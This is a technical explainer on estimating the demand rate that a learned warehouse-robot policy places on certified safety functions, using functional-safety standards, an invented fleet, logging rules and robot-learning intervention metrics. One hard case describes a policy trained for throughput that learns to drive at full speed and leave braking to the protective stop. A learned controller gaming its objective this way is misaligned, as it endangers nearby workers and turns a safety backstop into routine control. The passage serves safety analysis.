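# Estimating how often a learned robot policy calls on its safety functions, from activation logs

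## Learned policies, safety functions and the demands between them

A learned policy is a trained controller that turns sensor readings into robot motion. Companies that run such a policy near people usually back it with separate, certified safety functions, which bring the robot to a safe state when a preset condition is met. A demand is a situation that requires a safety function to act. The demand rate is the expected number of demands per hour at risk, meaning an hour in which a demand could have arisen and been counted. The main evidence for this rate is the log in which the robot's safety controller records every stop.

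The vocabulary comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems and how reliably they work. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, applies to every industry. IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries, and IEC 62061 covers machines. These standards were written with pumps, valves and presses in mind, but their quantities can be applied, with some care, to a robot running a learned policy.

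### One robot, two layers

One example of a robot with a learned policy is a mobile manipulator, a wheeled base with an arm on top, that carries boxes between warehouse shelves. Many times a second, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a command for the wheels and the arm. A second layer can override that command. A laser scanner on the base monitors a zone around the robot, called the protective field, and triggers a protective stop if an object is inside it. A speed monitor compares the measured speed with a limit. A force limit stops the arm when it presses too hard against something. In the usual design, none of these takes input from the policy, so a badly trained policy cannot switch them off.

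Suppose a worker steps out from behind a shelf. If the policy brakes early, the worker never comes inside the scanner's protective field and no demand arises. If the policy keeps driving, the field reaches the worker while the robot is still moving. This is a demand, specifically a policy demand, because the policy's own motion caused it. The scanner triggers a stop, and the log records an activation, which is any occasion on which a safety function acted, whether or not anything required it to.

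Commercial hardware follows this pattern. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* lists limits on speed, force, power and momentum among the functions of the company's arms, and the testing body TÜV Rheinland has certified all of them to Performance Level d, the second-highest reliability grade in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. Two independent channels monitor each other, so a single fault cannot disable a function. External laser scanners and light curtains trigger what the company calls a safeguard stop, in which the arm halts and holds its position with the drives still powered. For an emergency stop, a person presses a red button, the arm makes a controlled stop, and the drives then lose power.

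Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe the general designs for such a robot. In one, a supervisor confines the learned component to a safe subset of its possible actions. In another, a simple back-up built without AI takes over when a detector finds an unsafe condition. The back-up may just be a safe null action, such as a protective stop, which delays work in the warehouse but requires no judgement about what the policy should have done.

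The certificate covers only the second layer. ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprinted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the fullest published account of why. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not address the use of AI in safety-related systems, and some forbid it. The report sorts AI components into three classes by how far existing standards can cover them, and predicts that deep learning models will mostly fall outside the fully covered class. For the hardest class, it reports no known adequate set of methods at the time of publication.

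An engineer who programs a robot to follow a fixed path can work out from the program where the robot will go. Engineers often have no complete model of a trained network's behaviour to reason from, and gaps in the training data may stay hidden until the robot encounters a situation the data didn't cover. The operator therefore has to measure how often the policy proposes a dangerous motion.

### What a demand is, and what it is not

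Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) point out in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* that IEC 61511 does not formally define a demand. They take it to mean a process state or event, defined in advance, to which the safety function has to respond. The contents list of CENELEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024), a guide for machines and process plants, has separate headings for the demand rate, the rate of initiating events and the safety demand rate. Two analysts who each report "the demand rate" of a machine may well have counted different things.

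IEC 61508 ties a safety function to a specific hazardous event, so a demand exists only relative to a condition that somebody has written down in advance. If a learned policy swings a box over the plane that the scanner monitors and towards a worker's head, the motion is dangerous but places no demand on the scanner. A demand rate therefore includes only the dangerous proposals that some safety function covers.

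A demand also exists whether or not the function responds. If dirt is blocking the scanner when the worker steps out, the situation still requires a stop, but the function does not trigger one, so the log has no entry for that demand.

### PFD, PFH and the three demand modes

Two numbers describe how reliable a safety function is. PFD is the average probability that the function fails when a demand arises. PFH is the average frequency of its dangerous failures, per hour. The standards grade both into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with the bands that Lundteigen and colleagues reproduce:

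| SIL | PFD | PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |

Universal Robots equates its own grade with SIL 2 in safety performance, while noting that the two grades come from different methods.

Which number applies depends on the demand mode. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the modes as IEC 61508 defines them, and those of IEC 61511 have the same boundaries:

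- Low demand: the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year.
- High demand: the function acts only on demand, and demands come more than once a year.
- Continuous: the function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

These definitions date from 2010. A new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A draft of the new edition's definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), still lists all three modes.

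For a function in low demand the arithmetic is a multiplication:

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

If demands double, the PFD has to halve to keep the hazard rate the same. Lundteigen and colleagues work this through for a safety valve on a gas flare. At two demands a year, the valve's safety function needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. At twenty a year, the same valve's safety function needs a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3.

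Multiplying the demand rate by PFD overestimates the rate of hazardous events when demands are frequent. For a function without redundancy, PFD is roughly λτ/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that the function's own diagnostics miss and τ is the time between proof tests, the periodic checks that reveal these failures. On average, a failure occurs halfway through the interval, so the function is unavailable for the remaining half. The illustrative failure rates in the flare example add up to 4.1 per million hours, or about 0.036 a year. With one proof test a year, PFD is about 0.018. At one demand a year, the product is 0.018 hazardous events a year, which is reasonable. At twenty demands a year it is 0.36, ten times the function's failure rate. The formula counts every demand between a failure and the next test as a separate hazardous event, but in practice the first missed demand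 should expose the fault and lead to a repair.

The product exceeds the failure rate once the demand rate passes 2/τ, or two demands per test interval. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 had a second boundary between low and high demand at this rate. Above that rate PFH is the better guide, since for a single channel it is roughly λ and does not grow with the number of demands. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) adds that designing to a PFD target in high demand can lead to over-engineering. IEC 61511 nevertheless permits either measure for high demand and gives no guidance on the choice.

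The boundary at one demand a year is partly a convention, but it is close to the rate at which the two measures agree. Analog Devices, a chipmaker, notes on its engineering blog that they agree at about one demand per 10,000 hours, and a year has 8,760 hours. The table's limits for SIL 2 are consistent with this, since the upper limit for PFD, 0.01, times one demand per 10,000 hours gives 0.000001 per hour, the upper limit for PFH.

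PFH is an upper bound on the frequency of hazardous events only if the safety function is repaired soon after it fails. Lundteigen and Rausand state this as an assumption in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. The assumption is reasonable for a plant where a missed demand ends in a burst vessel. But a warehouse robot whose scanner has failed may pass a worker without touching them, and the scanner will then still be broken at the next demand.

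Safety functions on machines normally operate in high-demand or continuous mode. IEC describes IEC 62061 as a standard for control systems in these modes, and Lundteigen and Rausand contrast machines with process plants, where a separate control system handles normal operation and the safety system seldom has to act. The warehouse robot resembles both. Its control and protection are separate, as in a refinery, but its scanner may have to act several times a day. Some of its functions are harder to classify. If the safety layer continuously adjusts the robot's speed according to the distance of the nearest person, it is arguably operating in continuous mode, and there are no separate demands to count.

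### AI outside the safety function

A policy outside the certified layer can still be relevant to functional safety. TR 5469 grades uses of AI by their influence on a safety function. Usage Level D covers AI that is segregated well enough to have no influence. Usage Level C covers AI that is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, such as an AI technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system".

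The warehouse policy fits that example. Separate wiring and processors keep it from corrupting the scanner's software, but they don't affect how often it drives at people. A note to Level C mentions AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. A policy that steers a heavy robot does not really fit that description, but the example and the main definition still cover it. The report's sample classification also restricts Level C to learning that takes place offline, during development, so a robot that kept learning in the warehouse would fall outside Level C.

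The level does not measure danger. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the German Institute for Occupational Safety and Health objected, while the report was still in draft, that the scheme takes no account of the actual risk from the whole system and its application. For example, a policy that causes one demand a year and a policy that causes one an hour are both Level C.

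A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation and will set requirements rather than provide information. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, the scope of its first part includes using safety functions without AI to keep an AI system safe. This is the two-layer arrangement, but the scope does not mention demand rates. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed in April 2026.

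### An invented fleet

The arithmetic here uses an invented fleet of 20 mobile manipulators working in one warehouse under policy version A. A policy version is one fixed set of weights and settings, as deployed. Each robot moves for 16 hours a day. After about a month, the fleet has run for 12,500 powered hours, 10,000 of them in autonomous motion. The log holds 1,240 protective stops, none caused by the force limit.

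The demand mode of the invented fleet's scanners is easy to settle. A robot that moves 16 hours a day accumulates 5,840 hours a year, so 10,000 hours amount to about 1.7 robot-years. At one demand per robot per year, the log would hold one or two genuine demands, so nearly all of the stops would have to be false for the scanners to count as low demand. The force limit's demand mode is harder to settle. An empty log does not establish that it is low demand, because a function that has to act once a year could easily record no activations in 1.7 robot-years.

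The demand rate is much harder to get. Dividing 1,240 logged stops by 12,500 powered hours gives 0.099 log entries per hour, or about one every ten hours. This differs from the demand rate for four reasons.

Not every activation in the log reflects a demand that the policy caused. Some activations occur without any demand, as when dust in front of the scanner stops a robot in an empty aisle. Reliability engineers measure these unintended activations separately, as the spurious trip rate. Others respond to real demands that something other than the policy caused, as when a worker walks up to a robot that is standing still. Counting either kind makes the policy look worse than it is, and removing them requires sorting rules that give the same result whoever applies them.

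The invented fleet was powered but not in autonomous motion for 2,500 hours. A robot on its charger cannot drive toward anyone, so including those hours lowers the estimated rate. Dividing by only the 10,000 hours in motion gives 0.124 per hour from the same log, a quarter more than the rate per powered hour. Some of the hours in motion may not belong in the time at risk either.

The log records what the safety functions did, so its 1,240 entries don't include demands the scanner failed to respond to, called unrevealed demands. This omission is dangerous because it makes the demand rate look lower than it is, and the more demands the scanner misses, the lower the apparent rate.

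All 1,240 stops happened under version A of the policy. If the operator retrains the policy next month, the robots may take corners faster or keep farther from people, and the old count will describe a controller that no longer drives the fleet. A longer log reduces the statistical uncertainty only while the policy and the warehouse stay much the same.

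## Which log entries count as demands

An analyst can seldom tell from the log alone whether an activation was a response to a demand, and has to reconstruct the situation from whatever else the robot recorded at the time, such as camera frames, speeds and positions. For the invented fleet, this work reduces 1,240 protective stops to 480 demands, of which the policy caused 60.

### Kinds of entry

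| Entry | Trigger | What the log typically holds | When it is a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Any safety function that commands a stop | Time and type of stop, sometimes the input or limit responsible | When the function's preset condition really held |
| Protective-field violation | An object in the scanner's field | Time and field, in the scanner's own memory | When a real object was in the field |
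| Safety-rated speed reduction | A safety input, such as a signal that someone is near | A change of mode, without a stop | When the risk assessment relies on the slowdown |
| Force or speed limit trip | A measured force or speed above its limit | The limit, often with the joint and the value | When the excess was real and not a measuring error |
| Emergency stop | A person pressing the button | The press, but not the reason for it | Not in itself, but it may conceal one |

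The label on a log entry does not reliably identify which safety function acted. Universal Robots uses "protective stop" both when a scanner triggers a stop and when the arm stops because it exceeded a force limit. The company's arms also stop when they detect an internal fault, and these stops are not demands. An analyst therefore needs to know which input or limit caused each stop.

A protective-field violation and a protective stop are often two records of one event. The scanner stores the violation and the robot's controller stores the stop, so anyone who pools the two logs without matching the time stamps will count the event twice.

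Slowdowns are harder to classify because either layer can cause them. Many scanners also monitor a warning field that extends beyond the protective field. According to *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), an article by the safety scanner maker SICK, warning fields slow the vehicle early enough that objects rarely enter the protective field. If the warning signal goes to the ordinary controller, the slowdown is not a demand, because no safety function acted or had to act. The same is true when the policy itself slows down for a worker in view of its cameras.

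If the signal goes to a safety input, the slowdown may well be a demand. On Universal Robots' arms, one such input switches the safety system from its normal limits to a reduced set. If the risk assessment relies on the lower speed to protect someone, each switch is a demand on the speed-limiting function. In the invented fleet, the warning fields send their signal to the ordinary controller, so the 1,240 entries include no slowdowns.

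Whether a motion counts as a demand also depends on which limits apply. An arm moving at 0.8 metres per second could be under its normal speed limit but over the limit for reduced-speed mode. Most limit trips come from the policy's own motion, but a person leaning on the arm can also exceed a force limit, and an incorrectly entered payload weight may distort the force estimate and cause a spurious trip.

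The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023) makes emergency stop devices a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute. A person decides when to press the button, whereas a demand depends on a preset condition. The worker may have pressed it because the scanner had failed to react, in which case there was a demand with no activation. Or the worker may have pressed it so early that nobody can tell whether the scanner would have had to act, which makes the episode censored. Emergency stops therefore belong on a separate list, and someone should review each one.

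### The counting rule

Before opening the log, the operator writes down the condition under which each safety function must act. The European Union's regulation requires manufacturers to establish the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment, so the risk assessment is the natural source for these conditions. For the invented fleet's scanners, the condition is an object inside the protective field. Any object counts, not only a person, so a robot also places a demand on its scanner when it drives so close to a shelf upright that the upright enters the field.

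The operator then works through the log in four steps. For the invented fleet they give these figures:

| Step | Taken out | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with all protective stops | | 1,240 |
| Merge re-triggers of one event | 400 | 840 |
| Remove spurious activations | 300 | 540 |
| Remove tests | 60 | 480 |
| Attribute the cause | 420 to people | 60 to the policy |

After a scanner stops one of Universal Robots' arms, the arm can resume automatically or wait for a manual reset. Automatic restart can cause re-triggers, as when a worker at the edge of the field stops the arm, steps back half a pace, and stops it again a few seconds later. The operator merges entries for the same robot and object until the field has been clear for a fixed time, say ten seconds. Too short a time leaves duplicates, while too long a time merges separate demands and makes the estimated rate too low.

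Repeat activations add very little risk, because a scanner that worked five seconds ago has almost certainly not failed since. They also come in clumps, while the usual methods for putting a confidence limit on a rate assume that events are independent. An analyst could still argue for counting them all, since the scanner had to work each time. Even if they are counted as one demand, the number of repeats is worth noting with the event, because a policy that drives at the same person after every restart has a fault that a single count would not show.

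Activations are merged before spurious ones are removed, so that one cloud of dust counts as one spurious event, however many stops it caused. A merged event that includes both dust and a person stays in the count.

According to SICK, dirt, dust, welding sparks and vibration can trip a scanner when nobody is there. The operator should remove an activation as spurious only on positive evidence, such as a camera frame showing an empty field. Unexplained stops remain in the count as demands. If the operator removed them, a fleet with poor records would appear to have a lower demand rate than the same fleet with good records.

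Tests are easier to identify because someone planned them. The invented log contains 60, or three per robot over the month. The operator should match each test to the maintenance schedule rather than delete every entry from maintenance hours, because a technician who walks in front of a moving robot during those hours creates a real demand. At the same step, the operator can also remove stops triggered by the enabling switch on a robot's handheld control panel. On Universal Robots' panels, releasing the switch or squeezing it fully triggers a stop, so a technician who is teaching the arm a new position may cause dozens.

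### Attributing the cause

To attribute a demand, the operator needs a test that two analysts can apply separately with the same result. One workable test is whether the person would still have been inside the field at the time of the recorded stop if the robot had braked normally from the moment the person came into its cameras' view. If so, the person caused the demand; otherwise, the policy did.

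A worker who walks up to a standing robot causes the demand, because braking would have changed nothing. So does a worker who steps out from behind a shelf into a spot the robot's field already covers. If the worker steps out five metres ahead and the robot drives on until its field reaches them, the demand counts as the policy's. It also counts as the policy's when the records lack the detail needed to apply the test, so that missing data can only raise the policy's rate.

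The test starts when the person becomes visible, so it does not penalise a policy for driving fast past blind corners. An operator could catch this by starting the test earlier and requiring the robot to slow down before every corner, but would then have to define careful driving, and analysts may disagree about the definition. The operator has to choose a version of the test before counting demands.

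All 480 demands count when assessing the scanner, because if it has failed, a person who walks into the robot's path is in as much danger as one the robot drives towards. Counting only the 60 demands caused by the policy would understate how often the scanner has to work by a factor of eight.

The policy is judged on the 60 policy demands because most of the other 420 would have occurred under any policy. If the operator moved the invented fleet to a busier warehouse, people would enter the fields more often and the total would rise, even with the same policy. Improvement would also be hard to see in the total. If retraining halved the policy demands from 60 to 30, the total would drop from 480 to 450, about 6%, which an operator could easily mistake for noise.

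A policy that prefers routes through crowded aisles will meet more people who step into its field, and the test attributes those demands to the people even though the policy's choice of route contributed to them. The smaller count is also sensitive to attribution mistakes. If analysts wrongly assigned 5% of the 420 to people, the true number of policy demands would be 81, which is 35% more than 60, while the total of 480 would not change. It therefore makes sense to have a second analyst repeat the attribution on a sample before anyone relies on the 60.

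### Hard cases

**Robot and person approach each other.** Suppose a robot driving at 1.2 metres per second and a worker walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second come into view of each other six metres apart. The robot's protective field reaches 1.5 metres ahead. The gap closes at 2.6 metres per second, so the field reaches the worker after about 1.7 seconds and the robot stops. If the robot had braked at one metre per second squared as soon as the worker came into view, it would have stopped within 0.7 metres. The worker would then still have been 2.9 metres away, outside the field, at the time of the recorded stop, so the demand is attributed to the policy.

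The test ends at the recorded stop because, if the analyst imagined the worker walking on for another second, the worker would enter the stationary robot's field and the analyst would attribute the demand to the person. Nobody knows what the worker would have done after the stop, and most people would probably have stepped aside.

**One event can trip two functions.** When a robot speeds towards a worker, it may exceed its speed limit a fraction of a second before its scanner's protective field reaches the worker. This is one demand in the policy's count, because there was one dangerous approach, and one demand in each function's count, because the speed monitor and the scanner each had to act. The function counts can therefore add up to more than the number of events. If the speed monitor stops the robot early enough, the scanner never has to act, so its count is lower than it would be without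 a speed monitor. Overlaps may become more common, since Universal Robots reports that the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-1 defines 15 safety functions, while the 2011 edition named four.

**The policy relies on the stop as a brake.** Developers may train a policy to move as many boxes as possible with the safety layer switched on. A protective stop may brake harder than the policy's own commands can, and if the robot restarts by itself, the stop takes little time. The policy may then learn to drive at full speed towards a shelf and leave the braking to the scanner. Each of these stops is a policy demand, even if the developers consider it routine, because without it the robot would have hit the shelf. In the log, such stops cluster at the same few places, and the policy commands no deceleration before them. If they make up a large share of the log, the scanner is arguably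 keeping the robot safe as part of normal operation, which is how the standards define continuous mode.

**The field is larger than the speed requires.** A protective field has to cover the distance the robot travels while the scanner and controller react, plus its braking distance. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at one metre per second squared, this is about 1.6 metres at 1.5 metres per second and only 0.3 metres at 0.5 metres per second, before any safety margins. Scanners can store several fields and switch between them as the speed changes, but SICK notes that switching adds to the response time, so an integrator might keep one large field for all speeds.

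With that single field, a robot creeping past a worker at a distance of one metre triggers a stop, even though it could have halted well short of the worker. The stop counts as a demand because an object was inside the field and the scanner had to respond. But it is a misleading measure of the policy, since it penalises the slow, careful approach that the operator wants. The operator should mark such demands and check whether each object was also inside the field required at the robot's measured speed. A comparison between two policies should use only the demands that pass this check.

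### How scanner settings change the count

By default, SICK's scanners must detect an object in two successive scans before they stop the robot. A setting called multiple sampling raises that number, which makes dust or sparks less likely to trip the scanner and reduces the time the robot spends stopped.

The number of consecutive detections required to trigger a stop can have a large effect on the log. If the invented fleet's scanners make 25 scans a second, and each scan has an independent chance of about 1 in 1,700 of a false detection, then requiring two in a row would produce roughly the 300 spurious stops in the log over 10,000 hours. Requiring three would reduce that to fewer than one. Real dust stays in the air for longer than one scan, so the actual reduction would be smaller, but a technician could still eliminate a large part of the 1,240 entries in an afternoon without changing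 the policy.

The same change also hides some real intrusions. A hand that crosses the edge of the field in 60 milliseconds is there for only one or two scans. It stops the robot about half the time at the default setting, and never when three scans are required. If the written condition for a demand is any object in the field, the missed intrusion is still a demand, though it leaves no activation in the log. It isn't a demand if the condition includes a minimum duration that the hand doesn't reach.

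Extra scans can also add demands. Each one delays the stop, so the robot travels further and needs a longer field. At 1.5 metres per second, two extra scans take 0.08 seconds and lengthen the field by 12 centimetres. Anyone who would have been less than 12 centimetres outside the old field now triggers a stop. SICK says that, across the whole chain of scanner, controller and connections, field size can differ by ten metres or more in some cases. A change of settings may therefore sharply reduce the raw number of entries while increasing the number of policy demands.

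The operator should record the scanner settings with the count and start a new count when the settings change. If the fleet stores raw scan data, it is better to choose one reference field and one minimum duration and recompute the demands from the data for the whole period. This makes counts from different months or sites comparable, at least for the scanner.

### Intervention rates in robot-learning papers

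Researchers who train robot policies often publish an intervention rate, but recent papers define an intervention in quite different ways, and none of the definitions matches a demand. The published rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the demand rate.

In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics (2026) ran a robot policy continuously for an hour and counted an intervention whenever the robot exceeded its task's time limit or an operator aborted the run, for instance with an emergency stop. Dividing the running time by the number of interventions gives the average time between them. On a real humanoid robot doing logistics work, the company's policy averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions (about 26 an hour), against 46.1 seconds (about 78 an hour) for a rival policy. The simulated figures have a narrower definition and count only exceeded time limits, because simulation has no operator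 to abort the run.

This count would include a warehouse robot that takes too long to pick up a box, which endangers no one, but not one that swings the box past a worker's face and still finishes on time. The invented fleet's 60 policy demands in 10,000 hours and the 26 an hour for Tommoro's robot are counts of different events, so the fleet's rate, though thousands of times lower, doesn't show that the fleet is safer.

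In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) use a learned detector that compares the robot's behaviour with expert demonstrations and calls for a person's help when the difference exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs would exceed it, and adjust it as the detector makes mistakes. In a test on hanging a mug on a holder, the detector raised a warning in about 18% of the successful attempts and missed about 22% of the failed ones. Some false alarms occurred merely because the robot spent a long time on the grasp. A lower threshold would raise the intervention rate even if the policy stayed the same.

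Reported improvements also depend on these choices. Over two rounds of retraining, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with Yu and colleagues' system and by 8.8 points with Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches the robot throughout. Yu and colleagues' system also started with more interventions, because after a failure it moves the robot back to an earlier position and asks a person to help restore the scene. Part of the difference in improvement may therefore come from the two methods' rules for calling a person.

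In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) have an operator decide when the policy has gone off track and take over. They start many training episodes from positions in which the policy has failed before, because corrections there teach it more. In one of their examples, the policy succeeds 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures fall in a quarter of the starting positions. If the operator stepped in at every failure, evenly spread starts would give an intervention in 14% of episodes. Starting only from the difficult quarter would give one in about 53%, nearly four times as many with the same policy. The intervention rate therefore depends on how the data were collected as well as on the policy. Each takeover also cuts the episode short, so the log can't show whether a safety function would have had to act.

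*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, uses "intervention" in yet another sense, to mean the point at which a safety mechanism enters the system: during planning, in the policy, or while the robot is moving. According to the survey, reliability is evidence of safety only when researchers tie it explicitly to a reduction in hazards. Intervention rates generally lack that link. To obtain a demand rate from such experiments, researchers would have to publish safety-function activations separately, along with the conditions that triggered them.

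### What European law requires machines to log

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its health and safety requirements, in Annex III, include two logging duties that might seem to cover activations.

One logging requirement applies to control systems in general. They must keep a tracing log of data about any "intervention" and of the versions of safety software uploaded since the machine went on the market, and the log must be available for five years after the upload. The most natural reading is that this log records changes to the software, not protective stops, because elsewhere in the annex the European Union uses "intervention" for interference with hardware or software, and the five years run from a software upload. A draft European standard supports this reading, since it deals with protecting machines against corruption and its keywords include the tracing log,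 according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026).

The other duty applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. A scanner's decision to stop the robot could well count as such a decision. It is less clear that the duty covers the warehouse robots, since their policy's weights stay fixed between releases and "self-evolving" suggests a machine that changes by itself.

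Both logs exist only to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks for it. Neither duty covers operating hours, causes or positions, which an operator needs for a demand rate. The annex also requires autonomous mobile machines to alert a remote supervisor to dangerous situations, but that provision doesn't require anyone to store the alerts. The duty to collect evidence of changes to a machine's software or configuration is more useful here, because an operator could use that evidence to date a change to a scanner setting and split the count at that day.

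The AI amendment to the EU Machinery Regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change the logging requirements in Annex III. It amended Articles 8, 20 and 47. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists only two earlier changes, a correction of dates in 2023 and emergency procedures in 2024.

New duties may follow, however. The amendment moves machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules and instructs the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect provisions of the AI Act including Article 19, which covers the logs that high-risk AI systems generate automatically. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap before these requirements apply, giving the example of a forklift whose AI-based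 emergency brake fails to react to a person and leaves no record from which to establish the cause.

It is unclear whether the new requirements will apply to a policy outside the safety layer. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amended AI Act excludes AI that serves only purposes such as automation or convenience from the definition of a safety component, but includes AI whose failure could endanger people. A policy that steers a heavy robot automates work, but its failure could also endanger people. The manufacturer might reply that the certified scanner prevents the harm. The scanner usually contains no AI, so requirements for AI systems would not by themselves oblige anyone to log its stops.

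## Time at risk, and demands cut off before they could be seen

To turn the invented fleet's 60 policy demands into a rate, the operator has to divide them by the time at risk, which is the number of hours in which a policy demand could have arisen and the operator could have counted it. This excludes hours on the charger and any hours in which a robot moves with its scanner muted, perhaps to dock against a wall. The robot may well drive at people while its scanner is muted, but the operator can't count those approaches.

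The hours also have to match the demands. The 480 demands on the scanners include some caused by workers walking up to a robot that was standing still, waiting for a job. If the scanner was active, those waiting hours count toward the scanner's time at risk but not the policy's. An operator who reports both rates from one log will therefore often need a different denominator for each.

### Hours, tasks or encounters

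We can calculate at least four different rates from the invented fleet's month. For the lower two rows of the table, suppose the robots move 24 boxes an hour, cameras recorded a person coming within five metres of a moving robot 9,000 times, and 45 of the 60 policy demands involved a person rather than a shelf or a pallet.

| Denominator | Total for the month | Policy demands | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
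| Powered hours | 12,500 | 60 | 4.8 |
| Motion hours | 10,000 | 60 | 6.0 |
| Task cycles | 240,000 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Encounters with people | 9,000 | 45 | 5.0 |

Powered hours are the easiest to measure, since they require only an hour meter, but they depend on how the site charges its robots. If the operator left every robot switched on overnight, the month would have 15,000 powered hours, and the rate would fall from 4.8 to 4.0 even if the robots drove the same way.

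An analyst can measure time at risk in powered hours, as long as they use them throughout. A robot in this fleet is on for 20 hours a day and moves for 16, so rates of 4.8 per 1,000 powered hours and 6.0 per 1,000 motion hours both give about 35 policy demands per robot per year. Multiplying the powered-hour rate by a year of motion hours gives 28 demands, a fifth too few.

A rate per task favours fast policies. If the robots moved 30 boxes an hour and still caused 60 demands in 10,000 hours, the rate per task would drop by a fifth, but people in the aisles would face as many dangerous approaches as before. *Habilis-β* reports robot runs in which Tommoro's policy completed 124 tasks an hour and a rival completed 19. Tommoro's policy needed about a third as many interventions per hour as the rival, but only about a twentieth as many per completed task (about 0.2 against 4.1). Interventions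 are not demands, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

Encounters come closest to counting the opportunities for harm, and a rate per encounter is less sensitive to how busy the warehouse is. But if the encounter count comes from the policy's own cameras, it omits people the cameras missed, who may be the people the robot drove at. An analyst who then matches demands to encounters will lose the demands involving those people. A rate per encounter also doesn't reflect the improvement when a policy meets fewer people by keeping to empty aisles.

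Motion hours are probably the best main denominator for the invented fleet, because the hazard rate formula uses demands per unit of time and the policy can cause a demand only while the robot moves.

### Time spent stopped

Even motion hours can include time when the policy can't cause a demand. A controller may log autonomous operation as one block that includes protective stops. The policy can't cause another demand during a stop, so that time should be subtracted from the time at risk.

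An operator who has the length of every stop can simply subtract. With only an average length, the operator can use a formula:

true rate = m / (1 − m s)

Here m is the number of activations per clock hour and s is the mean length of a stop, in hours. In T clock hours the robot makes mT stops, which last mTs hours in total. That leaves T − mTs hours at risk, and dividing the mT activations by those hours gives the formula. Physicists correct radiation counters in the same way, because many counters cannot register another particle for a short time after detecting one.

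The invented fleet has 1,240 stops in 10,000 hours, so m is 0.124 per hour. Its robots restart by themselves after half a minute on average, so the total stopped time is about 10 hours and the correction is about 0.1%. If someone had to walk over and reset the robot, and this took 15 minutes on average, the stops would add up to 310 hours and the corrected activation rate would be 0.128 per hour. The policy demand rate needs the same deduction, because stopped time is not time at risk, whatever caused the stop. The half-minute stops leave that rate at 6.0 per 1,000 hours, while the 15-minute stops would raise it to 6.2, which is 60 demands divided by the remaining 9,690 hours.

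The correction is much larger for robots that stop often. A robot that stops for two minutes six times an hour is stationary a fifth of the time, so its true rate is 7.5 per hour at risk. With two-minute stops, the log can never contain more than 30 activations per clock hour, however bad the policy. A true rate of 30 per hour at risk appears in the log as 15 per clock hour, and a true rate of 60 appears as 20, so the logged rate rises by only a third when the demand rate doubles.

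This can also distort a comparison between two policies. *Habilis-β* reports averages of 137.4 and 46.1 seconds between interventions, based on the whole wall-clock length of each run. If each recovery had taken 20 seconds of that time, the two policies would have run for about 117 and 26 seconds between interventions, and the ratio between them would be 4.5 instead of 3.

### Quiet and crowded shifts

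An average demand rate can be correct for one month and still fail to predict the next, because working conditions can change. Suppose that 6,000 of the invented fleet's motion hours fell in quiet night shifts, with 6 policy demands, and 4,000 in crowded day shifts, with 54. The rates are 1.0 and 13.5 per 1,000 hours, so the average of 6.0 fits neither shift. If the operator moves work into the day so that 80% of the hours are crowded, the average rises to 11.0, even though the policy drives the same way as before in each shift.

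The average can also fall when both rates rise. In a month with 8,000 quiet hours and 2,000 crowded ones, the two rates could rise to 1.25 and 15 per 1,000 hours while the average dropped by a third, to 4.0. A manager who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the robots had become safer.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give an example with task success. They divide operation into four kinds of scenario, in which a robot succeeds 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% of the time. When the 86% scenario grows from 5% to 20% of operation, mostly replacing the easiest one, overall success falls from 96.2% to 94.25%, which would miss a 95% target even though the policy and hardware are unchanged.

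They also propose measuring how far the mix has moved by taking half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. This is 0.20 in their example. For the invented fleet, going from 40% crowded hours to 80% gives 0.40. The measure shows only that the mix of exposure has changed. If both shifts had the same demand rate, a large value would not matter.

The practical remedy is to record demands and hours separately for each kind of shift, then recompute the average rate, weighted by the mix of shifts expected next. This works only for conditions the fleet has met. If the robots have never worked in the loading bay, the log contains no rate for it to weight. Yang and colleagues treat operation in such an unassessed scenario as a reason to review whether that operation should continue.

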